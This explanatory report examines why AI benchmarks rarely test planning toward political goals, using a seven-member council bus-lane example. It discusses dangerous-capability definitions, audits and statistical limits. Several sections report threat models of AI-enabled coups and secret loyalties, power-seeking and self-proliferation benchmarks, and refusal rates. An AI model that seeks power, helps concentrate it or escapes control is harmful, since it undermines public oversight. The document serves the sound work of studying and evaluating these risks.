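# Testing AI on Planning Toward Social and Political Goals

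## What is planning toward social and political goals, and why measure it in AI?

A social or political goal is one that a person or group can reach only if other people, who have their own aims, decide or act in a certain way. Examples include winning a vote, holding a coalition together and getting a ministry to change a rule. Planning toward such a goal means working out what the people involved want and are likely to do, then choosing actions that lead enough of them to do what the goal requires.

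The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models and "agents". Large language models learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to requests. Developers build agents by giving these models tools and letting them act over many steps. Politicians, charities and companies already consult these systems. It is much less clear how well the systems plan toward goals that depend on other people than how well they write code or solve mathematical problems.

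### Political strategy and long-horizon planning

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave safety researchers a working definition of political strategy. The paper, whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, lists political strategy among nine "dangerous capabilities" for which developers should test their models. A model has this capability if it can do the "social modelling and planning" that an actor needs to win and use political influence, in settings with multiple actors and rich social context, "not just on a micro-level".

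In this definition, social modelling means working out what each person wants and how they are likely to respond. The "actor" may be the model itself or anyone who uses it. The remark about the micro-level excludes simple cases such as persuading one official to do one favour. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations, which test prediction. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI progress on these capabilities, also shows a forecasting test under political strategy, in the absence of a purpose-built benchmark.

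Long-horizon planning, a separate entry on the list, covers plans with many interdependent steps, often over a long time, which the model can adapt when it meets unexpected obstacles or adversaries. The model must also be able to plan this way in new settings without much trial and error. Some tasks require long-horizon planning but hardly any politics, such as moving a company's records from one computer system to another. Winning a council vote that depends on one afternoon's conversations takes political strategy but only a short plan. Most serious political goals require both, and trial and error is a poor way to learn to pursue them, because a council that has voted a proposal down may not consider it again for years.

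### A bus lane and seven council members

Suppose a residents' group wants a bus lane on its town's main road. The council has seven members, so the group needs four votes. Two members already support the lane and two oppose it. Of the other three, one worries about parking for the shops, one worries about the cost, and the last usually votes with the member who worries about the cost.

A plan worth the name would have to contain at least the following:

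- Who decides. The seven members vote, but somebody else may control the agenda, and the council's engineers may have to approve the design first.
- What each member wants, including the two opponents, whose reasons will shape what they do next.
- The order of the steps. The member who worries about the cost brings a second vote along, so the group has reason to settle the budget question early.
- The opponents' likely replies, such as a petition from shopkeepers or a motion to put off the vote.
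- A fallback, perhaps a six-month trial or a lane that operates only at peak hours.

These parts depend on one another. Shortening the bus lane would save parking spaces and money, and might win over all three undecided members. But it might also lose an original supporter who sees no point in a lane that stops before the worst of the traffic. A planner who considers the members one at a time will miss this tradeoff.

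### Predicting, persuading, writing a plan, carrying it through

Four different abilities tend to go under the same name, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Predicting events is the narrowest of these skills. A forecaster may correctly put the chance of the bus lane passing this year at 30 per cent and have no idea how to raise it. Forecasting requires understanding the council as it stands, and planning also requires understanding how the council would change depending on what the residents did.

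Language models have shown some skill at persuading individual people. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University describes an experiment from some months before the 2024 US presidential election. His team built a chatbot solely to move Harris supporters toward Trump and Trump supporters toward Harris. Conversations of about six minutes changed some people's preferences, and Rand estimates the effect at perhaps three to four times that of a standard political advertisement. But the researchers had already made the strategic decisions by choosing whom the chatbot would talk to and about what. A chatbot that could persuade the member who worries about parking would still have to work out that the member who worries about the cost is worth two votes.

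Writing a plan means producing a document that covers the whole problem. A plan is an open-ended output, meaning that no list of correct answers exists, and fluent writing can make a poor one look good. *Can AI Actually Make Strategic Decisions for Your Campaign Right Now?*, a column in Campaigns & Elections, a magazine for campaign professionals, describes giving a chatbot a common problem: most of a district lives in apartment complexes, where volunteers have trouble reaching people. The chatbot listed ten ideas. One was to coordinate with property managers, but the difficulty was that residents do not open their doors, not that volunteers could not get into the buildings. The columnist had already tried two of the others, with middling results. This is one person's judgment of chatbots from about 2025 and does not show what current models can do, but it identifies a useful complaint, that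 the ideas were reasonable in general but took no account of what the columnist knew about the place.

Carrying out a plan may take months, during which members change their minds and opponents respond to each move. It also takes resources that a written plan can't supply. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that AI can generate propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and a place on the platforms people use. *Machines & Influence* (2021) describes strategy, in military terms, as the plan for the larger political objective, which depends on the success of tactics, the methods of executing it.

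On a strict reading, Shevlane and colleagues' definition covers modelling and planning but leaves open who acts on the plans. They note that a user, or people the user hires, can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks. A model that could only write excellent plans would therefore still matter a good deal if someone competent carried them out.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. The stored answer is the ground truth, meaning the independently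 known right answer or real outcome against which researchers score an output. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all from leading research conferences up to 2024, 81.3 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching.

The word problems are a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the ability being studied. A proxy is necessary because an ability such as reasoning is what social scientists call a construct, which nobody can measure directly as they would a person's height, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A multiple-choice quiz on council procedure would have a perfect answer key and rank AI systems neatly. But it would have low construct validity as a test of whether a system could help the residents win four votes,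 because a clerk can know every rule of procedure without ever having won a vote.

Researchers can use statistics to partly check whether tests measure the ability they are meant to measure. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If forecasting contests and negotiation games both measured political strategy, systems that do well at one should tend to do well at the other, by more than their general competence would explain. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

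When a task has no answer key, graders can use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the bus-lane plan might award three points for noticing that winning one member's vote would also win another's, and one point for a sensible timetable. The grader may be a human expert or an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. AI judges did at least part of the scoring in 17.1 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks.

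Two readers can apply the same rubric and still disagree. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model write test items, each aimed at a certain range on a seven-level rubric. A second model then used the same rubric to judge each item's range. It matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 per cent of the 8,374 items, and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent.

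A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do or agrees to do. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), evaluation has concentrated on capability, partly because there is no proper formal model of propensity. Romero and colleagues argue that capability alone cannot explain or predict behaviour, and that this is most obvious when AI agents deal with people and other agents.

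Capabilities and propensities are also modelled differently. More of a capability is better, or at least no worse, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. Romero and colleagues therefore model each task with a lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*, and a system should succeed when its propensity *θ* lies between them. In the bus-lane case, for example, an adviser that is too risk-averse never lets the proposal come to a vote, while one that is not risk-averse enough forces the vote with only three members in favour.

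A single test score can mix capability and propensity. If a model scores zero because it refuses to plan a campaign against a councillor, the score reflects its propensity and is not evidence that it lacks the skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (successfully displaying it). Test results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to try to bring out a model's best performance.

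### Why safety researchers want to measure it

Safety researchers want to know the most that a model could achieve for somebody with bad intentions or in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues call these two routes to harm misuse and misalignment. The extreme harms they consider include the disempowerment of publics and governments. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

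Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how political strategy could contribute to such harm. It observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse to cooperate spreads power through a society. Advanced AI could weaken that check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into them, or a few people could gain exclusive access to advanced capabilities. The paper's examples of these capabilities include "cognitive resources for political strategy", propaganda and the search for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A leader with such access might use it to win large majorities, form useful alliances and dismantle checks and balances while maintaining plausible deniability.

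This part of the argument depends largely on a few people having exclusive access to AI capabilities. The April 2025 report argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check, so it recommends sharing strategic capabilities widely, ideally with the public. The argument also assumes AI far beyond what existed when the report appeared, and it relies on scenarios and historical comparisons, not measurements of any model. A reader who doubts that a few people could keep such a lead for long will find the danger smaller.

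Even so, the report gives a practical reason for testing. It recommends having safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, so someone has to track how close AI is to that point. It also warns that an AI model may struggle to recognise such misuse within a single session, because some of it is hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and it recommends that AI projects log use and review it across many sessions. Residents counting votes for a bus lane and an official trying to undermine a constitution need much the same skill, and a capability test would measure that skill regardless of its purpose.

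### Why the users of AI advice want to measure it

Governments, charities and firms want to know whether a model gives the typical user good advice. The quality of its average answer and the risk of a confident mistake matter more to them than the best of a hundred attempts.

People in government and charities already use AI, although it is not yet clear how well it plans toward social and political goals. Jacobs reports in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight* that Ulf Kristersson often consulted chatbots "for a second opinion" while prime minister of Sweden. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* found that 79 per cent of charities in a survey with 807 responses routinely use AI, though that figure covers all uses, not just political advice.

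Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, warns that high scores on technical benchmarks may give such users false confidence. He asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, to act as a member of a high-level political committee and assess the UK's compensation scheme for victims of infected blood. The model advised against adopting the regulations and recommended revising them to add timelines, a budget allocation and an impact assessment. Turobov considered this outside sensible political decision-making because it treated a grave moral debt as a matter of procedure. His example is a single trial, assessed only by his own judgement, of a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A defender of the model could say that compensation schemes do fail for lack of budgets and timelines.

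The evidence on business advice is somewhat firmer. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave several leading models seven basic business dilemmas, such as whether a company should stand out from its competitors or sell a standard product cheaply. The models mostly chose the fashionable option, whatever the company's circumstances. Levina (2026) adds that the pattern held across thousands of simulations. These were business choices, not political plans, but the same fault would be serious in politics. The residents' group can find general advice about building a broad coalition in any handbook, but it lacks advice specific enough to change if one of the seven members changed.

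## Why do existing benchmarks rarely test it?

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two campaign groups that looked for a suitable test. In January 2026 they released TakeOverBench, the tracking website mentioned above. According to the site, they evaluated dozens of public benchmarks and matched the most rigorous and relevant ones to the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed.

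Several capabilities have a reasonably close benchmark. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page pairs cyber-offence with CyBench, AI development with MLE-bench, and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself) with RepliBench. The page has no entry for deception. For political strategy, the groups settled on ForecastBench, which measures how accurately models forecast real events.

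TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page gives two reasons for using ForecastBench: forecasting is a fundamental part of strategic planning, and there are "limited alternatives in this domain". The page acknowledges that ForecastBench does not directly measure political strategy. It also gives a reason for not using Welfare Diplomacy, a strategy game for AI players. Such games capture some aspects of political strategy, but it is uncertain how closely they correspond to real political decisions.

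The choice follows an example that Shevlane and colleagues gave, but the scores show how much the proxy differs from the ability. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had the best result on TakeOverBench, 23 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent stands for the best forecaster in the data. It had a crowd's forecast to work from, and without one, no model on the page scored above 12 per cent. So the "political strategy" score depends a good deal on how well a model uses other people's predictions.

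The search was not exhaustive. One contributor commented under the release post that they had done most of the literature review themselves, so the groups may have missed something. But people who campaign about AI takeover had good reason to want a purpose-built test of political strategy, and they are unlikely to have overlooked a well-known one. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory also acknowledge that nobody knows at what level these capabilities become dangerous, and that even if somebody did, benchmarks could not always measure that level reliably.

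### What the audits counted

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted what popular benchmarks contain, using categories from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code turns the EU AI Act into specific commitments for developers of the most capable models, and it lists capabilities and propensities that they should consider when they assess large-scale risks. Political strategy is not on the list. The nearest entries are "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" and the capacity to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive".

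The researchers reviewed the public documentation of five leading developers and selected five benchmarks that these companies used, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. The researchers then used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the Code's categories it tested, which could be more than one.

| Category in the Code | Questions | Share of all questions |
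|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 | 0.4% |
| Manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.3% |
| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance or power-seeking | 15 | under 0.01% |

Even the 851 planning questions probably have little to do with politics. Big Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of task that earlier models did poorly on, supplies 574 of them, and Humanity's Last Exam supplies 217. Each question in the collection has a stored answer, which makes it hard to test a plan whose success depends on how other people react.

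Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2 per cent of the questions in their audit bear on "harmful manipulation", one of the Code's four main risks. This figure could easily mislead, because they count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only the 642 questions in the table test whether a model can influence anybody.

The audit has limits. It deliberately left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and its AI judge agreed substantially but not perfectly with human experts on capabilities (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). More importantly, it covered only six question-and-answer benchmarks, a small part of the field, so a low count in these six does not prove that no test exists elsewhere. For example, the audit found no questions on AI research and development, but MLE-bench, which TakeOverBench uses, tests something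 close to it.

Benchmarks for AI agents are more likely than other benchmarks to test planning toward social and political goals, because agents act over many steps and sometimes deal with people. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to jobs and skills in a US government database of 1,016 occupations, and checked some of the matches by hand.

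The tasks are overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management makes up 1.4 per cent of the examples and legal work 0.3 per cent, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers. The benchmarks barely cover "Interacting with others", one of the database's four broad groups of skills. Wang and colleagues label only two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, "Social". Two others, TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning, are named for planning, but each covers less than a tenth of the database's job families.

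Occupations are an imperfect guide to political planning, because managers spend much of their time on budgets and schedules, and someone can campaign for a bus lane without being paid for it. But if benchmark makers were testing political planning under another name, it would probably show up in management, law or dealing with people, and they neglect those areas.

Safety benchmarks, which focus more on harm than usefulness, rarely test this kind of planning either. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 per cent test only risks the designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts, and that 79 per cent rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. That format works well for testing whether a model will write an insult, but much less well for testing a group's plan to win a vote on a seven-member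 council, because the plan may win three of the four votes it needs and damage the group's chances next year.

In an early 2025 opinion piece written from a policy perspective, Turobov similarly argued that even broader tests, such as BIG-bench and SafetyBench, cover common sense, ethics and legality but cannot show how a system would handle conflicting interests or the power relations behind a policy. He gave no counts, but the later audits mostly support his argument.

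### Plans that a program can check

AI researchers have studied planning for decades and have a reliable method for scoring one kind of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to language models, partly to remove subjective judgement from the assessment.

A classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state *I* and a goal *G*. The domain lists the actions available. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action is possible. It also has effects: the facts it makes true (*add*) and the facts it makes false (*del*). If *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, then after the action the set is:

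(*s* − *del*) ∪ *add*

A program called a validator starts from *I* and goes through the plan one action at a time. It checks that each action's preconditions hold, then updates the set of facts. The plan passes if every fact in *G* is true at the end.

In one PlanBench problem, the goal is to get an orange block on top of a red one. The shortest plan takes four moves. GPT-4, a model from 2023, used six because it needlessly lifted the red block off a blue one first. The validator still accepted the plan because it reached the goal. A task can have many correct answers and still be easy to mark if someone can write down exactly what each action does.

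Nobody can write that list for the town council, so the validator can't check a plan. A conversation with the member who worries about parking may win her over, annoy her or change nothing, depending on who talks to her and what the shopkeepers told her that morning.

Where the list does exist, models have improved very quickly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. The strongest conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5, from an earlier generation, solved none. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the task descriptions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive with the best programs. The older finding that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date for problems of this kind. But the result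 is weak evidence about planning in politics, where most of the difficulty is working out what an action will do.

Developers can also use automatically checkable tasks to train models. *PlanningBench* (2026), for example, generates planning problems with verifiable answers both to compare models and to train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One worry is that models trained this way learn the test and little else.

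Wang and colleagues conclude that designers choose what to benchmark based more on convenience than on employment or economic value, favouring work that they can specify in a short written instruction and verify easily. They infer this from which work the benchmarks cover and did not ask the designers. Valmeekam and colleagues provide more direct evidence by stating their own aims, but only for one benchmark. Given both sources, ease of checking is the best-supported explanation for the gap.

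### Demand, cost and caution about politics

Another common explanation is that AI companies build tests for the work their customers pay for, which is largely programming. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks with jobs and wages, and found that management is one of the most valuable fields in the economy and one of the least tested. If benchmark makers followed money alone, they would test management more. However, software is useful in almost every industry, as the researchers also point out, so a better programming model may be worth more to an AI company than programmers' wages suggest.

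Cost is an easier reason to document. Wang and colleagues found that tasks written by people tend to cover a wider mix of work and skills than automatically generated ones, many of which capture only simplified fragments of a job. Checking progress at intermediate points gives a better picture of performance on a long task, but is expensive at scale. Few of the agent tasks the researchers analysed outside computing, business and office work had more than six steps.

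Frequent model releases also leave less time for slow tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company now releases models more often and so needs "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. It keeps slower methods, such as expert testing and laboratory studies, for deeper checks on what the automated tests find. A six-month campaign with real council members could not be one of the automated tests. Even ready-made tests are not always run promptly. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory complained that nobody had run RepliBench on new models for almost a year.

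The time scales are also very different. For long-horizon planning, TakeOverBench uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The website first set 100 per cent at eight-hour tasks, then raised that to 40-hour tasks after a commenter objected that eight hours was too low a bar for an AI takeover. Someone also remarked under the same post that people can hardly start a viable company on a plan that takes about a week of work. The residents' campaign would also last longer than that, though much of the time would be spent waiting for meetings.

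Caution about politics may also play a part, though this is an inference. OpenAI prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. A company with such a rule has little to gain from publishing its model's lobbying score, whether high or low. It might also fear that manipulators would use a public test as a guide. OpenAI does not cite either concern as a reason for leaving political planning untested, and academic researchers have not filled the gap, even though they face no such commercial embarrassment.

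### What safety frameworks track

Developers publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks determine which tests a company must run before a release. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion was the closest of these to political strategy, though it is only one part of it.

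In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but does not say which ones they fail. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it continues to study persuasion and investigate misuse outside the framework.

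Political strategy would probably fail the same criteria. A government that slowly weakens its courts may do enormous damage without causing a countable number of deaths, and the damage may take years to appear. The criteria also require that a capability be measurable, so a company without a good test has grounds not to track political strategy, and then has less reason to pay for a test.

OpenAI's framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. The main objection in thezvi's blog commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is that persuasion was left off even this list. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, read the decision more neutrally, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

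The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. The framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release instead of testing models beforehand. The framework sets no capability tiers for manipulation. It sets three for cyber offence, and the highest includes a model that can devise and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a general goal, which is a form of planning against opponents.

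OpenAI's argument for monitoring is reasonable, because influence operations depend on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a company can observe in real use but not in a laboratory. Monitoring works less well for private advice, because an official who asks for a plan to sideline a rival may leave no public trace that a company could connect to the model.

Google DeepMind's framework also has a capability level for harmful manipulation. The company sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the most serious threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. But a test of manipulation, like a test of persuasion, would leave out most of the planning.

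### Tests with political names

Some benchmarks have titles that suggest they test planning toward social and political goals. MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, measured how much AI players sought power in text-based adventure games. It mainly tested propensity, as part of a line of research on whether models would pursue power for themselves. The players chose from actions already written into the games, so they never had to come up with a plan.

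*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) measured the political values of eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions, free healthcare and a city's policy on immigrants. Each scenario has four stages: a conflict, a clash of loyalties, outside pressure such as an approaching vote, and a resolution in which the model explains what it sacrificed. Three AI judges scored the answers on ten traits, including egalitarianism, respect for tradition and deference to authority. Seven of the eight models scored left of centre, but the judges also gave a deliberately balanced answer a moderately left-leaning score, so the midpoint of the scale is uncertain.

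The stage with the approaching vote looks most like political planning, but the model's task there is to state what it will not give up. Khetan and Khetan do not score whether it could win the vote. They do rate "commitment" from 0 to 5, giving the top mark for a strong stance and a commitment to act on it. A good strategist might well score lower, because winning a council vote sometimes requires keeping a position flexible until some members have spoken.

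*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match in subject, as it deals with people who ask AI for help gaining power. The researchers note that earlier work on this kind of use was largely theoretical. Their 576 main requests vary the setting, the user's existing position and the size of the group affected. They sent these, along with 192 control requests that models often refuse for other reasons, to 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones.

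Models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power without any gain to the user, and 23.6 per cent of requests in which the user would take power from another party. The order was the same for all 24 models. They refused 20.3 per cent of control requests, so power grabs did not meet unusual resistance overall. The scale of the grab made more difference, with refusals rising from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

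Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent across models, and models refused power-related requests about government more often than those in the average setting. These rates measure propensity, but they show how much refusals could distort a test of capability.

Martorell and colleagues used an AI judge that counted a reply as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal. Any real help counted as compliance, even if the model had first objected or helped only in part. A clumsy plan that would lose a vote therefore got the same mark as a brilliant one that would win it.

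## Why is it hard to say whether a political plan is good?

To score a brilliant political plan above a clumsy one, a grader needs a standard for judging political plans. No such standard is as firm as GSM8K's stored answers or PlanBench's validator, and most of the reasons for this would remain even if graders were perfectly fair and had unlimited time.

### Many workable plans and no agreed goal

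The residents who want a bus lane could win four votes by settling the budget question first, shortening the lane or proposing a six-month trial. They could also wait for the next election and hope for a friendlier council. A test can't store one of these plans as the only correct answer. Even if it stored a long list of approved plans, a model would lose marks for a good idea that the list's writer had missed.

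*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls social policy problems "wicked", a term still in use, and contrasts them with the "tame" problems that science developed to deal with. A wicked problem has no definitive description, and policies that respond to it "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". One person may see the problem on the town's main road as slow buses, another as too many cars, and a third as struggling shops. Each description points to a different plan, so a grader who adopts one has already decided part of the answer.

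Much of the difficulty comes from disagreement about values. Rittel and Webber argue that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. A bus passenger and a shopkeeper can agree on every fact about a bus lane and still disagree about whether it was a success.

Two members of the residents' group can also disagree about which plan is better because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that one plan has a 50 per cent chance of winning the full-length lane, which has a value of 10, and another has an 80 per cent chance of winning a shorter lane. If the short lane is worth 5, the ambitious plan is better, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 against 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the short lane is worth 7, the cautious plan is better, with 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 against 5. The two plans are equal when the short lane is worth 6.25, and a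 grader cannot determine from facts about the council whether it is worth more or less than that.

Side effects also make it hard to say whether a plan is good. A plan might win the vote but leave one councillor feeling tricked, or use up goodwill that the group will need for its next proposal. It may also harm people outside the group, such as residents of the side streets that drivers would use instead.

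A test designer can reduce the disagreement by stating the goal and its limits in advance, such as winning four votes by June within a fixed budget and without misleading anyone. Rittel and Webber allow for this, since they accept talk of "optimal solutions" once someone has imposed severe qualifications. But deciding what to settle for is a large part of politics, and a model that is given its goal does not have to do it. This is usually acceptable for a capability test, because many users have a definite goal. A high score would then be good evidence of skill at reaching a given goal, but weak evidence of skill at choosing a sensible one.

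### Opponents who reply

Advocacy is hard to evaluate partly because political opponents fight back, according to the Tamarack Institute's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, which summarises a 2011 article by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt.

Suppose the residents must choose between quiet talks with the undecided members and a public campaign. Their chance of winning depends on whether the shopkeepers organise against the lane. The figures are again invented.

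| Residents' plan | Chance if shopkeepers do nothing | Chance if shopkeepers organise |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet talks | 70% | 30% |
| Public campaign | 55% | 50% |

If *q* is the probability that the shopkeepers organise, quiet talks succeed with probability 0.70 − 0.40*q* and the public campaign with probability 0.55 − 0.05*q*. The talks are more likely to succeed if *q* is below about 0.43, and the campaign is more likely to succeed if *q* is above that. Two graders can therefore both reason correctly and still prefer different plans, because they disagree about how likely the shopkeepers are to organise.

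The shopkeepers may also respond to what the residents do. A public campaign might prompt them to organise, while quiet talks might go unnoticed. In that case *q* is different for each plan, and the fair comparison is 50 per cent for the campaign against 70 per cent for the talks. If news of the talks leaks and annoys people, the comparison changes again.

The opponents may have an AI adviser too. A plan that works well against unaided shopkeepers may bring no advantage once they ask the same model how to stop the lane. A test against unaided opponents is the relevant one for a safety researcher who worries about one group having exclusive access to the model, but it probably overstates what a charity would gain from a product anyone can buy.

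### One history and a great deal of luck

Suppose the council approves the lane by four votes to three, eight months after the residents adopted an AI system's plan. By then the AI developer may well have replaced the model that wrote the plan. The residents still do not know whether the plan worked. The member who worried about the cost may have changed her mind because of a government grant, in which case the lane would have passed anyway.

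Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let *u* be the case in question, here this council in this year. Let *Y<sub>t</sub>*(*u*) be the result if the residents use the plan, and *Y<sub>c</sub>*(*u*) the result if they do not, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The plan's effect is:

*Y<sub>t</sub>*(*u*) − *Y<sub>c</sub>*(*u*)

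After the vote, everyone knows that *Y<sub>t</sub>*(*u*) is 1. The effect is 1 if the council would otherwise have rejected the lane, and 0 if it would have approved it anyway. Nobody can observe both results for the same council in the same year, so nobody can observe the effect.

Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Without the AI system's plan, the residents would usually have followed a plan of their own, perhaps a decent one. Test designers therefore have to specify whether they are comparing the AI system's plan with the residents' own plan or with doing nothing.

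He describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a thing behaves the same way each time, as a scientist might after carefully studying laboratory equipment. This fails for a council, because the members remember the first vote when they take the second. The other way is statistical. Researchers use the plan in some cases and the alternative in others, then estimate the average effect across many cases instead of the effect in any single one.

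The statistical approach suits benchmarks rather well because it could show whether an AI system's plans do better on average than the plans people would otherwise use, which is what someone choosing between systems wants to know. It cannot show whether the plan for this particular bus lane was good.

The trouble is the number of cases. A councillor falls ill, a bus accident makes the news, or the finance department finds a hole in the budget, and a poor plan wins or a good one loses. Researchers need enough contests for such accidents to even out. A standard formula for the number in each group, or "arm", is:

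*n* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the chances of winning without and with the plan. The value of *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when the plan makes none. The value of *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a difference if the plan raises the chance of winning from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>.

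Suppose the plan raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, which any campaign would be glad to have. Then:

*n* = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The study needs about 385 contests in each arm, or 770 in all. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives nearly the same number, 389. If the plan raises the chance only from 50 to 55 per cent, the formula gives about 1,560 contests per arm. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) explains that halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed.

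These numbers also depend on the contests being independent, and two votes on the same council are not. With 20 contests in each arm, the same formula worked backwards gives roughly a one in ten chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. A single win is weak evidence. An assessor who thought a plan equally likely to have a 50 or a 60 per cent chance of winning should be only about 55 per cent confident in the higher figure after one victory.

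Forecasters of American presidential elections have the same problem with real data. Their predictions are much easier to score than plans, because everyone eventually learns who won. But these elections happen only once every four years, so it may take decades to learn how reliable the forecasts are (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*).

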